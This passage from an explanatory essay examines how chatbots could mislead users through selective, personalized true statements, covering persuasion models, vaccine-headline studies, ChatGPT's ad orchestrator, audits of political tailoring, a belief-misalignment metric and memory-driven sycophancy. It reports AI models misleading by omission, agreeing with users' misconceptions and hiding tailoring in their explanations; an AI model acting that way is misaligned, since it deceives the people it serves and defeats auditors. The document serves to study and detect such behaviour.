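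The result also depends on the assumptions that the challenger knows what each voter wants, that his messages stay private, and that only he can target voters. If both candidates could target voters equally well, the model predicts that they would reveal everything and voters would choose as if fully informed. The result also assumes that voters care about which policy they vote for, not only which one wins. Otherwise, a right-wing voter would reason that her vote matters only when left-wing voters have approved too, which means that x is at most 0.2. Her expected gain would then be −0.12, so she would refuse. Titova considers this last assumption reasonable for large elections, where a single vote almost never decides the outcome.

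Polarization makes targeting more effective. If right-wing voters' ideal policy moves from 0.4 to 0.5, the challenger's chance of winning rises from 30% to about 34%, because voters who are unhappier with the current policy will accept a wider range of alternatives.

A campaign still has to work out what to tell each voter. In *Persuading Voters*, Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019) studied how hard this is to compute when a candidate needs a fixed number of votes. They found an efficient method for choosing the best private messages. For a single public message, they proved that no efficient method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best achievable chance of winning. Such proofs concern the hardest cases, and a real election might be much easier. The private-message method also assumes the campaign already knows each voter's preferences.

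A public message is sometimes enough. Castiglioni and colleagues give an abstract example with three voters, adapted here to a hospital. A candidate will build one hospital in one of three towns, and each town has one voter. A voter gains 1 point if the hospital comes to her town and loses 1 if it doesn't. If the rival candidate wins, every voter loses 0.25. Without knowing the location, each voter expects to lose a third of a point if the candidate wins, so all three vote for the rival. If the candidate reveals the location, only the voter in that town votes for the candidate.

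Instead, she publicly and truthfully names one of the two towns that won't get the hospital. The voters in the other two towns now think they have a 50% chance of getting it, expect to break even, and vote for her. She wins by two votes to one every time, though one of her two supporters lives in a town that will get nothing.

### Small effects and a large audience

Vaccine news on Facebook gives some idea of what true but misleading statements can do when very many people see them. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines affected Americans' intentions to get vaccinated in early 2021. For each link, the researchers multiplied its effect on the intentions of someone who saw it by the number of people who saw it.

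To measure how headlines affected vaccination intentions, the researchers showed survey participants the headlines of 130 vaccine stories and asked about their intentions. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they then used ratings from other people and language software to predict the effect of the remaining links. The best predictor was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for a person's health. Facebook supplied the view counts.

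*Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives enough figures to estimate how much links flagged as misinformation by fact-checkers lowered the average user's intention to get vaccinated. The links got 8.7 million views, or about 0.037 for each of roughly 233 million American users. Seeing a false claim about the vaccine lowered a person's intention to get it by 1.5 percentage points, and 0.037 × 1.5 is about 0.06 points per user. The researchers' estimate for flagged links was 0.05 points.

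Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much as flagged links did. Each unflagged link had less effect on the people who saw it than a flagged link did, but people saw the unflagged links hundreds of millions of times.

The most viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story whose headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting the vaccine and that authorities were investigating. It got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. According to MIT Sloan, the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media never read past the headline. The headline was true, but it gave many readers the impression that the vaccine had killed him.

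The 46-fold figure measures persuasion away from vaccination, so it includes any story that gave readers an accurate picture of a rare risk. Unflagged stories can also be inaccurate, since fact-checkers don't see everything. Each story's headline was the same for every Facebook user who saw it, so the study shows that reach matters, but not whether tailoring does.

Multiplying by millions of views multiplies any error in the estimated effect per view. If the survey's estimate was twice the true effect of a headline, the total would be twice too large. The survey may have overestimated the effect, because participants read a headline that the researchers put in front of them, while Facebook users scroll past. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which seeing one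 piece of true or false vaccine information did not significantly change people's willingness to get vaccinated. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions. A small effect can still add up to a large total, but it is harder to distinguish from no effect.

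Real advertising has small effects too. In the first year of the vaccine rollout, 174 public health organizations tested about $40 million of pro-vaccine advertising on Facebook and Instagram in 819 randomized experiments. The campaigns raised the share of favourable survey answers by about half a percentage point on average. But they reached 2.1 billion people, so half a point amounts to more than 10 million people, at about $3.41 each.

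Chatbots now reach comparable numbers of people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in late September, reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users, and Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reported slightly more in December. A ChatGPT behavior that misleads one user in a thousand would mislead 1.2 million people.

That figure assumes that the misleading answer could reach every user. If only 1% of users ask about savings products in a given week, one in a thousand of them is 12,000 people. Effects measured in a laboratory are also likely to shrink outside it, because participants have to read about the subject, while ordinary users may never ask about it, may stop after one reply, or may check the answer with a friend. If the effect outside the laboratory were a tenth as large, the number would fall to 1,200.

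Many users ask about matters on which a misleading answer could hurt them. In *ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's*, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, told Kantrowitz that finance and health questions are a big part of what people now look up with ChatGPT, and that it gets about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. In future, users may also have less control over when AI systems address them. According to Mediasat, OpenAI's new personal agents, called dots, watch a user's email and calendar and point out changes unprompted.

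### Learning which fact works on whom

It is almost impossible for researchers to detect that a message persuades one more person in a thousand. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 50% to 50.1%, they would need about 3.9 million people in each of two groups. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, the largest described so far, had about 77,000 participants. A company with 1.2 billion weekly users could run the 7.8-million-person test on less than 1% of them.

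The same advantage helps a system learn which true statement works on which listener. Suppose that, among bank customers who worry about fees, 11% open an account after hearing about the low charges and 9% after hearing about past returns. To detect that difference reliably, the bank would have to try each fact on about 3,500 such customers, or 7,000 in all. With 20,000 customers, it could do this for two kinds of customer, while a system with 100 million could do it for 14,000. The system would need only a record of what each person heard and did, not a theory of why a fact works on someone.

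Sorting people into finer categories helps only if people in different categories respond differently, and in politics they often don't. But the model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to pick persuasive replies learned from at most tens of thousands of conversations. Chatbots that carry advertising can collect far more data, and that data is about purchases rather than politics.

ChatGPT began showing advertisements in the United States in February 2026 and later in other countries. *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей, которые загружают рекламодатели*, The Insider's Russian-language summary of tests by the technology site 404 Media, reports that the ads usually appear below the chatbot's answer for people on the free plan and a plan called Go. Earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI announced that its advertising trial had reached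 a revenue rate of more than $100 million a year in under six weeks.

A language model that OpenAI calls the orchestrator chooses the advertisements in ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), the orchestrator infers what a user wants over several turns of a conversation. It summarizes the conversation, writes a search query and retrieves matching advertisements. The system then filters and scores them and holds an auction among the best.

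Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* repeats an example from OpenAI in which a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator may then search for shoes for a hiking trip, although the user never connected the two. If the user has turned on personalized advertising, the orchestrator also considers what OpenAI calls nonsensitive information from past conversations. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland don't get personalized advertising at first.

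The orchestrator, which chooses the ads ChatGPT shows, is a listener model in commercial use because it predicts what a person will respond to from their remarks about other things. It doesn't choose the facts in ChatGPT's answers. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* reports OpenAI's statement that the orchestrator runs separately from the part that writes the answers, so advertising doesn't influence what the chatbot tells people. OpenAI also says that it keeps ads out of conversations about the user's health, mental health or politics, and that the orchestrator considers whether an ad is useful to the user before it considers the advertiser.

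Advertisers learn much less about listeners than OpenAI could. According to Search Engine Journal, they see totals such as views, clicks, spending and purchases, but not the conversations or search queries that led to them. A bank could run one advertisement about low charges and another about past returns and see which sold more accounts overall. But to find out whether the first works on people who complain about fees, it would need information that OpenAI doesn't share.

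It could get some of that information another way. The Insider reports that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to its users' accounts. An advertiser can't see which people matched, and can target a list only if the list has more than 25,000 matches. A bank that already knows which of its customers complained about fees could still show that group one fact and everyone else another. If 7,000 people on the list saw the advertisements, that would be enough to test two facts in the example above. Turning off personalization doesn't stop OpenAI from choosing advertisements based on the current conversation.

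Like thumbs-up ratings, clicks and purchases would show the bank which true statement works better, but not whether the buyers knew about the penalty.

### One slant for everyone

Human advisers mislead people too, but they don't all do it in the same direction. Suppose 10 million voters each ask one of 10,000 advisers about a referendum, and each adviser tips 3% of their 1,000 clients towards the side the adviser favours. If the advisers' opinions are as random as coin tosses, they change 300,000 votes in total, but most of the changes cancel out, and the typical net shift is about 3,000 votes. If all 10 million voters ask a single system that tips 3% of them the same way, it also changes 300,000 votes, but none of the changes cancel out. The single system could therefore decide a close referendum, even though each voter has the same chance of getting slanted advice in both cases.

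Human advisers' errors are not fully independent, because advisers read the same newspapers, take the same courses and sell products for the same few companies. The Tribune headline reached tens of millions of people without any chatbot. A single system makes errors more alike than they already are, but the more human advisers have in common, the smaller the increase.

Personalization can either hide this correlation or break it. The bank's assistant hides it, because someone who compared what it told A and B would see different facts even though the slant is the same. The factual sycophant breaks it by supporting whatever each user already thinks, so its effects on the two sides of a referendum could largely cancel out. It would leave people more certain and further apart, but might not change the result.

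### Why scale may also protect people

A company with more than a billion users has more to lose from a scandal than a single salesperson does. Making only true statements might not protect its reputation, since the sellers in the land negotiation judged a buyer who misled them with true statements almost as harshly as one who lied. But they did so only after learning the buyer's plan. A bank customer may not find out about the penalty for two years, and may then blame the bank instead of the chatbot.

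Reputation can also make selective truth more effective. The hospital candidate succeeds only because voters trust her to name a town that won't get the hospital. Castiglioni and colleagues assume that a sender announces a rule for choosing messages and sticks to it, and cite the argument that a sender protecting a long-term reputation has reason to do so. A chatbot with a record of accurate statements would be in a similar position. People would have reason to believe each fact it stated, but they couldn't tell from its record what it had left out.

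Repeated dealings help when people can see how earlier advice turned out, as the players in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment could. People who ask a chatbot for restaurant recommendations get feedback within days, and may learn that it leaves out high prices. People who ask about pensions or rare side effects may never get any feedback. Trust formed over small questions could then carry over to large ones, where it is least justified.

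Users can easily check one chatbot against a rival by asking the rival what is wrong with the savings product. But Titova's model suggests competition works best between equals. If only the challenger can send private messages, he keeps his advantage even when the incumbent advertises publicly. OpenAI claimed earlier in 2026 that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. Rivals also don't help if they have learned to leave out the same things, which is possible because companies train their models on much of the same text.

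Users can also show each other the messages they receive. In Titova's model, the challenger's advantage disappears if all voters see each other's messages, but he can still win if only some do. Suppose he sticks to his two messages, and some right-wing voters find out what he told the left. They now know that x is at most 0.2, and they vote against him. With 45% of voters on each side, he still wins unless about 89% of right-wing voters find out. If each side had only 26% of the voters, he would start with 52% of the vote and lose if about 8% of right-wing voters found out. So leaks protect voters best when the challenger has few votes to spare.

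A single system is much easier to test than a million speakers. A researcher can put the same question to a chatbot as a thousand invented customers, some worried about fees and some not, and compare which facts each one gets. Nobody could do that with every salesperson in a country. The test is harder when the answers depend on months of past conversations, because the invented customers would need a history too. But if the researcher finds that the chatbot doesn't tell trusting customers about a penalty, the company can correct this for all its users with one update, whereas a bank would have to retrain its staff branch by branch.

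## How could anyone detect misleading that differs from listener to listener?

A researcher can test whether a chatbot hides a penalty from trusting customers by inventing a thousand customers and comparing what it tells them. Checking its statements one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each is true. Customers can't spot it either, because each sees only the facts selected for them. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, points out that a user who gets a balanced answer can't know that someone else got a partisan one.

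Asking the chatbot to explain its answers may not help. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) describes an earlier test in which a chatbot recommended significantly different universities and neighbourhoods to users with different identities, while its explanations obscured these differences.

### Asking the same question as different people

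In a paired-profile test, invented customers all ask the same question. Researchers have to repeat each question many times, because a language model can answer the same user differently on different days. Suppose the savings assistant mentions the penalty to 90% of careful customers and 70% of trusting ones. About 60 conversations with each kind of customer would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 90% and 89%, the same chance would require about 15,000 conversations with each kind.

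A good test also needs controls. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes questions with no profile and questions with the profile of a very different person. If the wrong profile changes the answers as much as the right one, the model is reacting to the presence of a profile rather than to the particular user.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* shows why tests for differences between users should be repeated. The researchers simulated a ChatGPT user with typically Republican views, one with typically Democratic views and one who had revealed nothing. They stored the views either in ChatGPT's memory or in its custom instructions, a settings page where users describe themselves. When they asked for the world's three biggest problems, the answers based on memory put climate change first for the Democrat and environmental damage third for the Republican. With custom instructions,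 the Republican's list left out the environment altogether. But when the researchers asked for three news stories on two different days, the stories chosen were unrelated to the user's politics, and most of them changed between the two days even for the same user.

The researchers also measured how many distinct words the answers had in common. With the user's politics stored in memory, the answers given to the Republican shared 24% of their words with the answers given to the Democrat. They shared 23% with the answers the Republican got when the politics were stored in custom instructions instead. By that measure, changing the user's politics made no more difference than changing where the researchers stored them.

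The researchers also had trouble building the profiles. ChatGPT saved the Democrat's opinion on abortion only after eight messages. It saved nothing after 20 messages opposing diversity programmes, so the researchers told it directly to remember. An auditor who can't control what a system stores can't be sure which profile the test is using.

Timoneda's audit repeats each test far more often, with 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and type of user. It consists of 7,500 scripted conversations with six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. The scripted users revealed a randomly assigned view over several messages, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers from 0 to 10 and recorded when a model declined to take a position.

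On climate change, a score of 10 stood for the scientific consensus that warming is serious and human-caused. For four of the models, average scores differed by less than 0.2 points between strong sceptics and people who firmly accepted the science. Grok averaged 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing, but 6.8 for strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that people cause climate change but played down its severity, and about a quarter took the sceptics' side outright.

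Google's Gemma stayed close to the consensus whenever it took a position, but it took one in only about half of its answers to sceptics, compared with at least 96% of its answers to everyone else. Of the six models, Gemma came closest to misleading by omission. The average score hardly reflects this, because Gemma's answers to strong sceptics still averaged 9.5 when it took a position.

Answers about abortion varied more. GPT-5.5's average answer ranged from 4.8 for strong conservatives to 8.4 for strong liberals. Since that question has no agreed answer, the variation shows that the model tailored its answers, but not that it misled anyone.

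Timoneda scored the models' positions and refusals but not the facts they used, so two answers with the same score may give different evidence. A direct test of selective truth would combine randomly assigned users with a checklist of facts, like the six facts that Giannouris and colleagues looked for in each summary. It would also have to cover consumer apps and their memory features, whereas Timoneda accessed the commercial models through programming interfaces.

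Audits also go out of date. Timoneda saved conversations with an older release, Grok 3, which nobody outside the company can now query. If refusals count as neutral, the average answer on abortion changed little between Grok 3 and the newer release, from 5.1 to 4.7. But when Grok 3 took a position, it agreed with users on both sides, while the newer release agreed only with conservatives. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own tests for political bias, but according to Timoneda these tests vary the slant of the question and not the user.

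### Telling helpful tailoring from slanted tailoring

Responding differently to different user profiles can be good for users. *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026) cites a study in which people understood news articles better when software suggested questions suited to their level of comprehension. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes a bot that adapts its arguments to a person's preferred news sources and rhetorical style. A paired-profile test would find differences in both cases.

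We can compare three versions of the savings assistant, using the same customers and likelihood ratios as before. The product suits neither customer, and after hearing all four facts, each would think there was a 17% chance that it suited them.

| What the assistant mentions | Do A and B get different answers? | How sure each is that the product is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Charges to A, past returns to B, the penalty to both | Yes | 9% |
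| Charges to A, past returns to B, no penalty | Yes | 75% |
| The bank's size and age to both, no penalty | No | 67% |

A test that checks only for differences would flag the assistant that tells everyone about the penalty and pass the one that talks only about the bank, even though the second assistant misleads both customers.

A more useful test is to add back each missing fact and see how far the customer's belief moves. If A has heard about the charges and the penalty, adding the bank's size and age raises A's confidence from 9% to 17%, which probably wouldn't change A's decision. If A has heard only about the charges, adding the penalty lowers that confidence from 75% to 9%. The auditor needs a way to measure the customer's belief and a full list of relevant facts, which is feasible to compile for a savings product but much harder for immigration policy.

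### Measuring the listener's final belief

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, propose a measure called belief misalignment. They describe the world as a list of features, each true (1) or false (0), and ask how much further from the truth the listener is after a conversation than before it:

misalignment = (1/n) × (Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ after| − Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ before|)

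Here φᵢ is the true value of feature i, bᵢ is the listener's belief in it from 0 to 1, and n is the number of statements the speaker made. A positive score means the conversation left the listener further from the truth.

The researchers had language models hold conversations in which, for instance, a seller tried to get a buyer to visit a house. Another model estimated the buyer's beliefs. Twenty people then rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness, and the researchers compared their ratings with five automatic measures. Belief misalignment correlated most strongly with the human ratings, at 0.79, followed by a measure of how much the listener's beliefs change in any direction, at 0.74. A count of false statements reached 0.61. With only 60 conversations, the uncertainty range for the 0.79 correlation is about 0.67 to 0.87, so its lead over the second measure may be due to chance.

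They also used the measure as a training signal, penalizing a version of Llama 3.1 8B when it left the buyer with false beliefs in the house-selling task. Its misalignment score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-following version. Its score for getting buyers to visit also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40. They do not consider this a significant loss, but a company that earns money from the sale might. Telling a model to be truthful had mixed results. The misalignment score rose from 0.67 to 0.75 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and fell from 0.48 to 0.33 for a Gemma model.

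A low score in this test means that the seller no longer misled one simulated buyer, who had no reason to suspect deception. The formula can give a different result for a different listener. Suppose the only feature is whether the savings product suits A. It doesn't, and A starts out 50% confident that it does. The assistant mentions only the low charges. If A takes this at face value, A's confidence rises to 75% and the score is +0.25, which counts as deceptive. If A knows that the assistant is there to sell and reads its silence about penalties as bad news, A's confidence falls to 33% and the score is −0.17, which counts as informative. To catch misleading that varies between people, an evaluator has to run the measure on many kinds of listener and guess what those listeners would infer.

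The choice of features matters as much. Suppose the evaluator tracks only A's beliefs about whether the charges are low and whether there is a penalty. Both are true, and A starts at 50% on each. If the assistant mentions only the charges, A moves to 100% on the charges and stays at 50% on the penalty. The total error falls from 1 to 0.5, giving a score of −0.5, so an assistant that misleads by omission would look honest. Abdulhai and colleagues also compare the listener's final beliefs with their starting beliefs, not with what the speaker could have told them. So if A was already sure that the product was suitable and the assistant did nothing to correct this, the score would be zero.

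After a chat, evaluators could ask real customers, instead of simulated listeners, whether they can take their money out within two years. This would show what the customers believe, but only on questions the evaluators thought to ask.

### Publishing private messages

In Titova's election model, publishing every advertisement removes the challenger's advantage. She argues that voters who all have the same information will choose correctly as a group, even if the published messages leave things out.

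This protection depends on the voters wanting different things. If the bank published what it told A and B, A would learn that B had heard about past returns. A doesn't care about past returns, so A would still be 75% sure that the product was suitable. Publishing the messages would help A only if someone, perhaps a journalist or a rival bank, noticed that none of them mentioned the penalty.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) applies the idea to politics. According to the European Commission, it has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires clear labels on political advertisements and information on who paid for them, how much they cost and whether the advertiser used targeting. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force* reports that notices must also give the sponsor's contact details. The regulation also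 provides for a European repository of online political advertisements, where researchers could compare what different groups were shown.

In response, Google decided to stop serving political advertisements in the EU and Meta planned to do the same from October 2025, according to news coverage cited in the encyclopedia article *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. A repository can't hold advertisements that companies no longer run, and campaigns may move to channels that are harder to see.

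These rules fit chatbot answers badly. An advertisement has a sponsor and a fixed text that many people see. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found in company documentation that the ads now in AI assistants mostly have both, because companies present them as labelled units. An ordinary answer about an election or a savings account has no outside sponsor, and the system writes it once for one person. Publishing all such answers would also reveal what people had told the chatbot about their health and money.

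Labels inside a chat may not do much either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With a search engine that ranked the sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61% did. Adding a warning and labelling the sponsored books lowered this to 55%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Without the warning and labels, only 22% of people reported noticing any bias. The experiment measures persuasion and not misleading, because the sponsored books were selected at random and choosing one didn't mean making a worse choice.

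Companies could instead publish how their systems treat different users, without publishing anyone's conversation. Timoneda proposes that they report, for each topic, how many users get an answer, how much that depends on the user's identity, how much the answer changes with the user, and what a refusal conveys. Outside researchers could repeat the tests for every release, but they would need access to the version people use, including its memory.

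### Letting users see or switch off their profiles

A user who can open the stored profile may find out why they got a particular answer. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* explains that ChatGPT users can ask what it remembers, delete saved memories and turn the feature off. But ChatGPT also draws on past chats, and OpenAI's help pages don't explain how it chooses which ones to use, so a list of saved memories doesn't show all the information ChatGPT can use. Asking the chatbot could mislead the user further, since *OP-Bench* (2026) includes a test for models that confirm memories they don't have.

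Stored profiles can make answers less accurate. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which users voiced plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morality. They tested three memory systems with five families of models. Models using memory agreed with the misconceptions at rates up to 40% higher than when they had the conversations directly in their input. The memory systems tended to save what users had said and drop the context that corrected it. Three small changes to a memory system substantially reduced this agreement without making the system worse at recalling facts.

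These results suggest a problem with relying on users to do the checking. Suppose the assistant has saved the note "thinks the savings can be withdrawn at any time". Customer A, who believes this, will read the note and see nothing to correct.

Deleting the note or turning memory off might still help, but the effect probably depends on the system. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* reports that memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because Llama wrote poor profiles. Both papers compare systems with different information about the user, but neither measures whether people who inspect or edit their own profiles end up better informed. The trial of the TalkTuner dashboard, with 19 participants, was too small to settle that question.

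Turning memory off also leaves the model with the current conversation. All the models in Timoneda's audit could work out a scripted user's general politics from a few messages in the same chat. A system can also use a profile without giving any sign of it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots over time, researchers instructed a chatbot to personalize through content, tone and suggestions "rather than explicitly stating what you know". They also told it to use its reasoning traces, the text it writes before answering, to name the personal details it was drawing on. An auditor with access to those traces could see which details the chatbot reported using for each answer, though a model might not list everything that influenced it.

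Users who can turn memory off can run a small paired-profile test by asking the same question with memory on and off. If the assistant mentions the penalty only when memory is off, that is evidence that memory affects what it leaves out. If it leaves out the penalty both times, the answers will match and the test won't reveal the omission.
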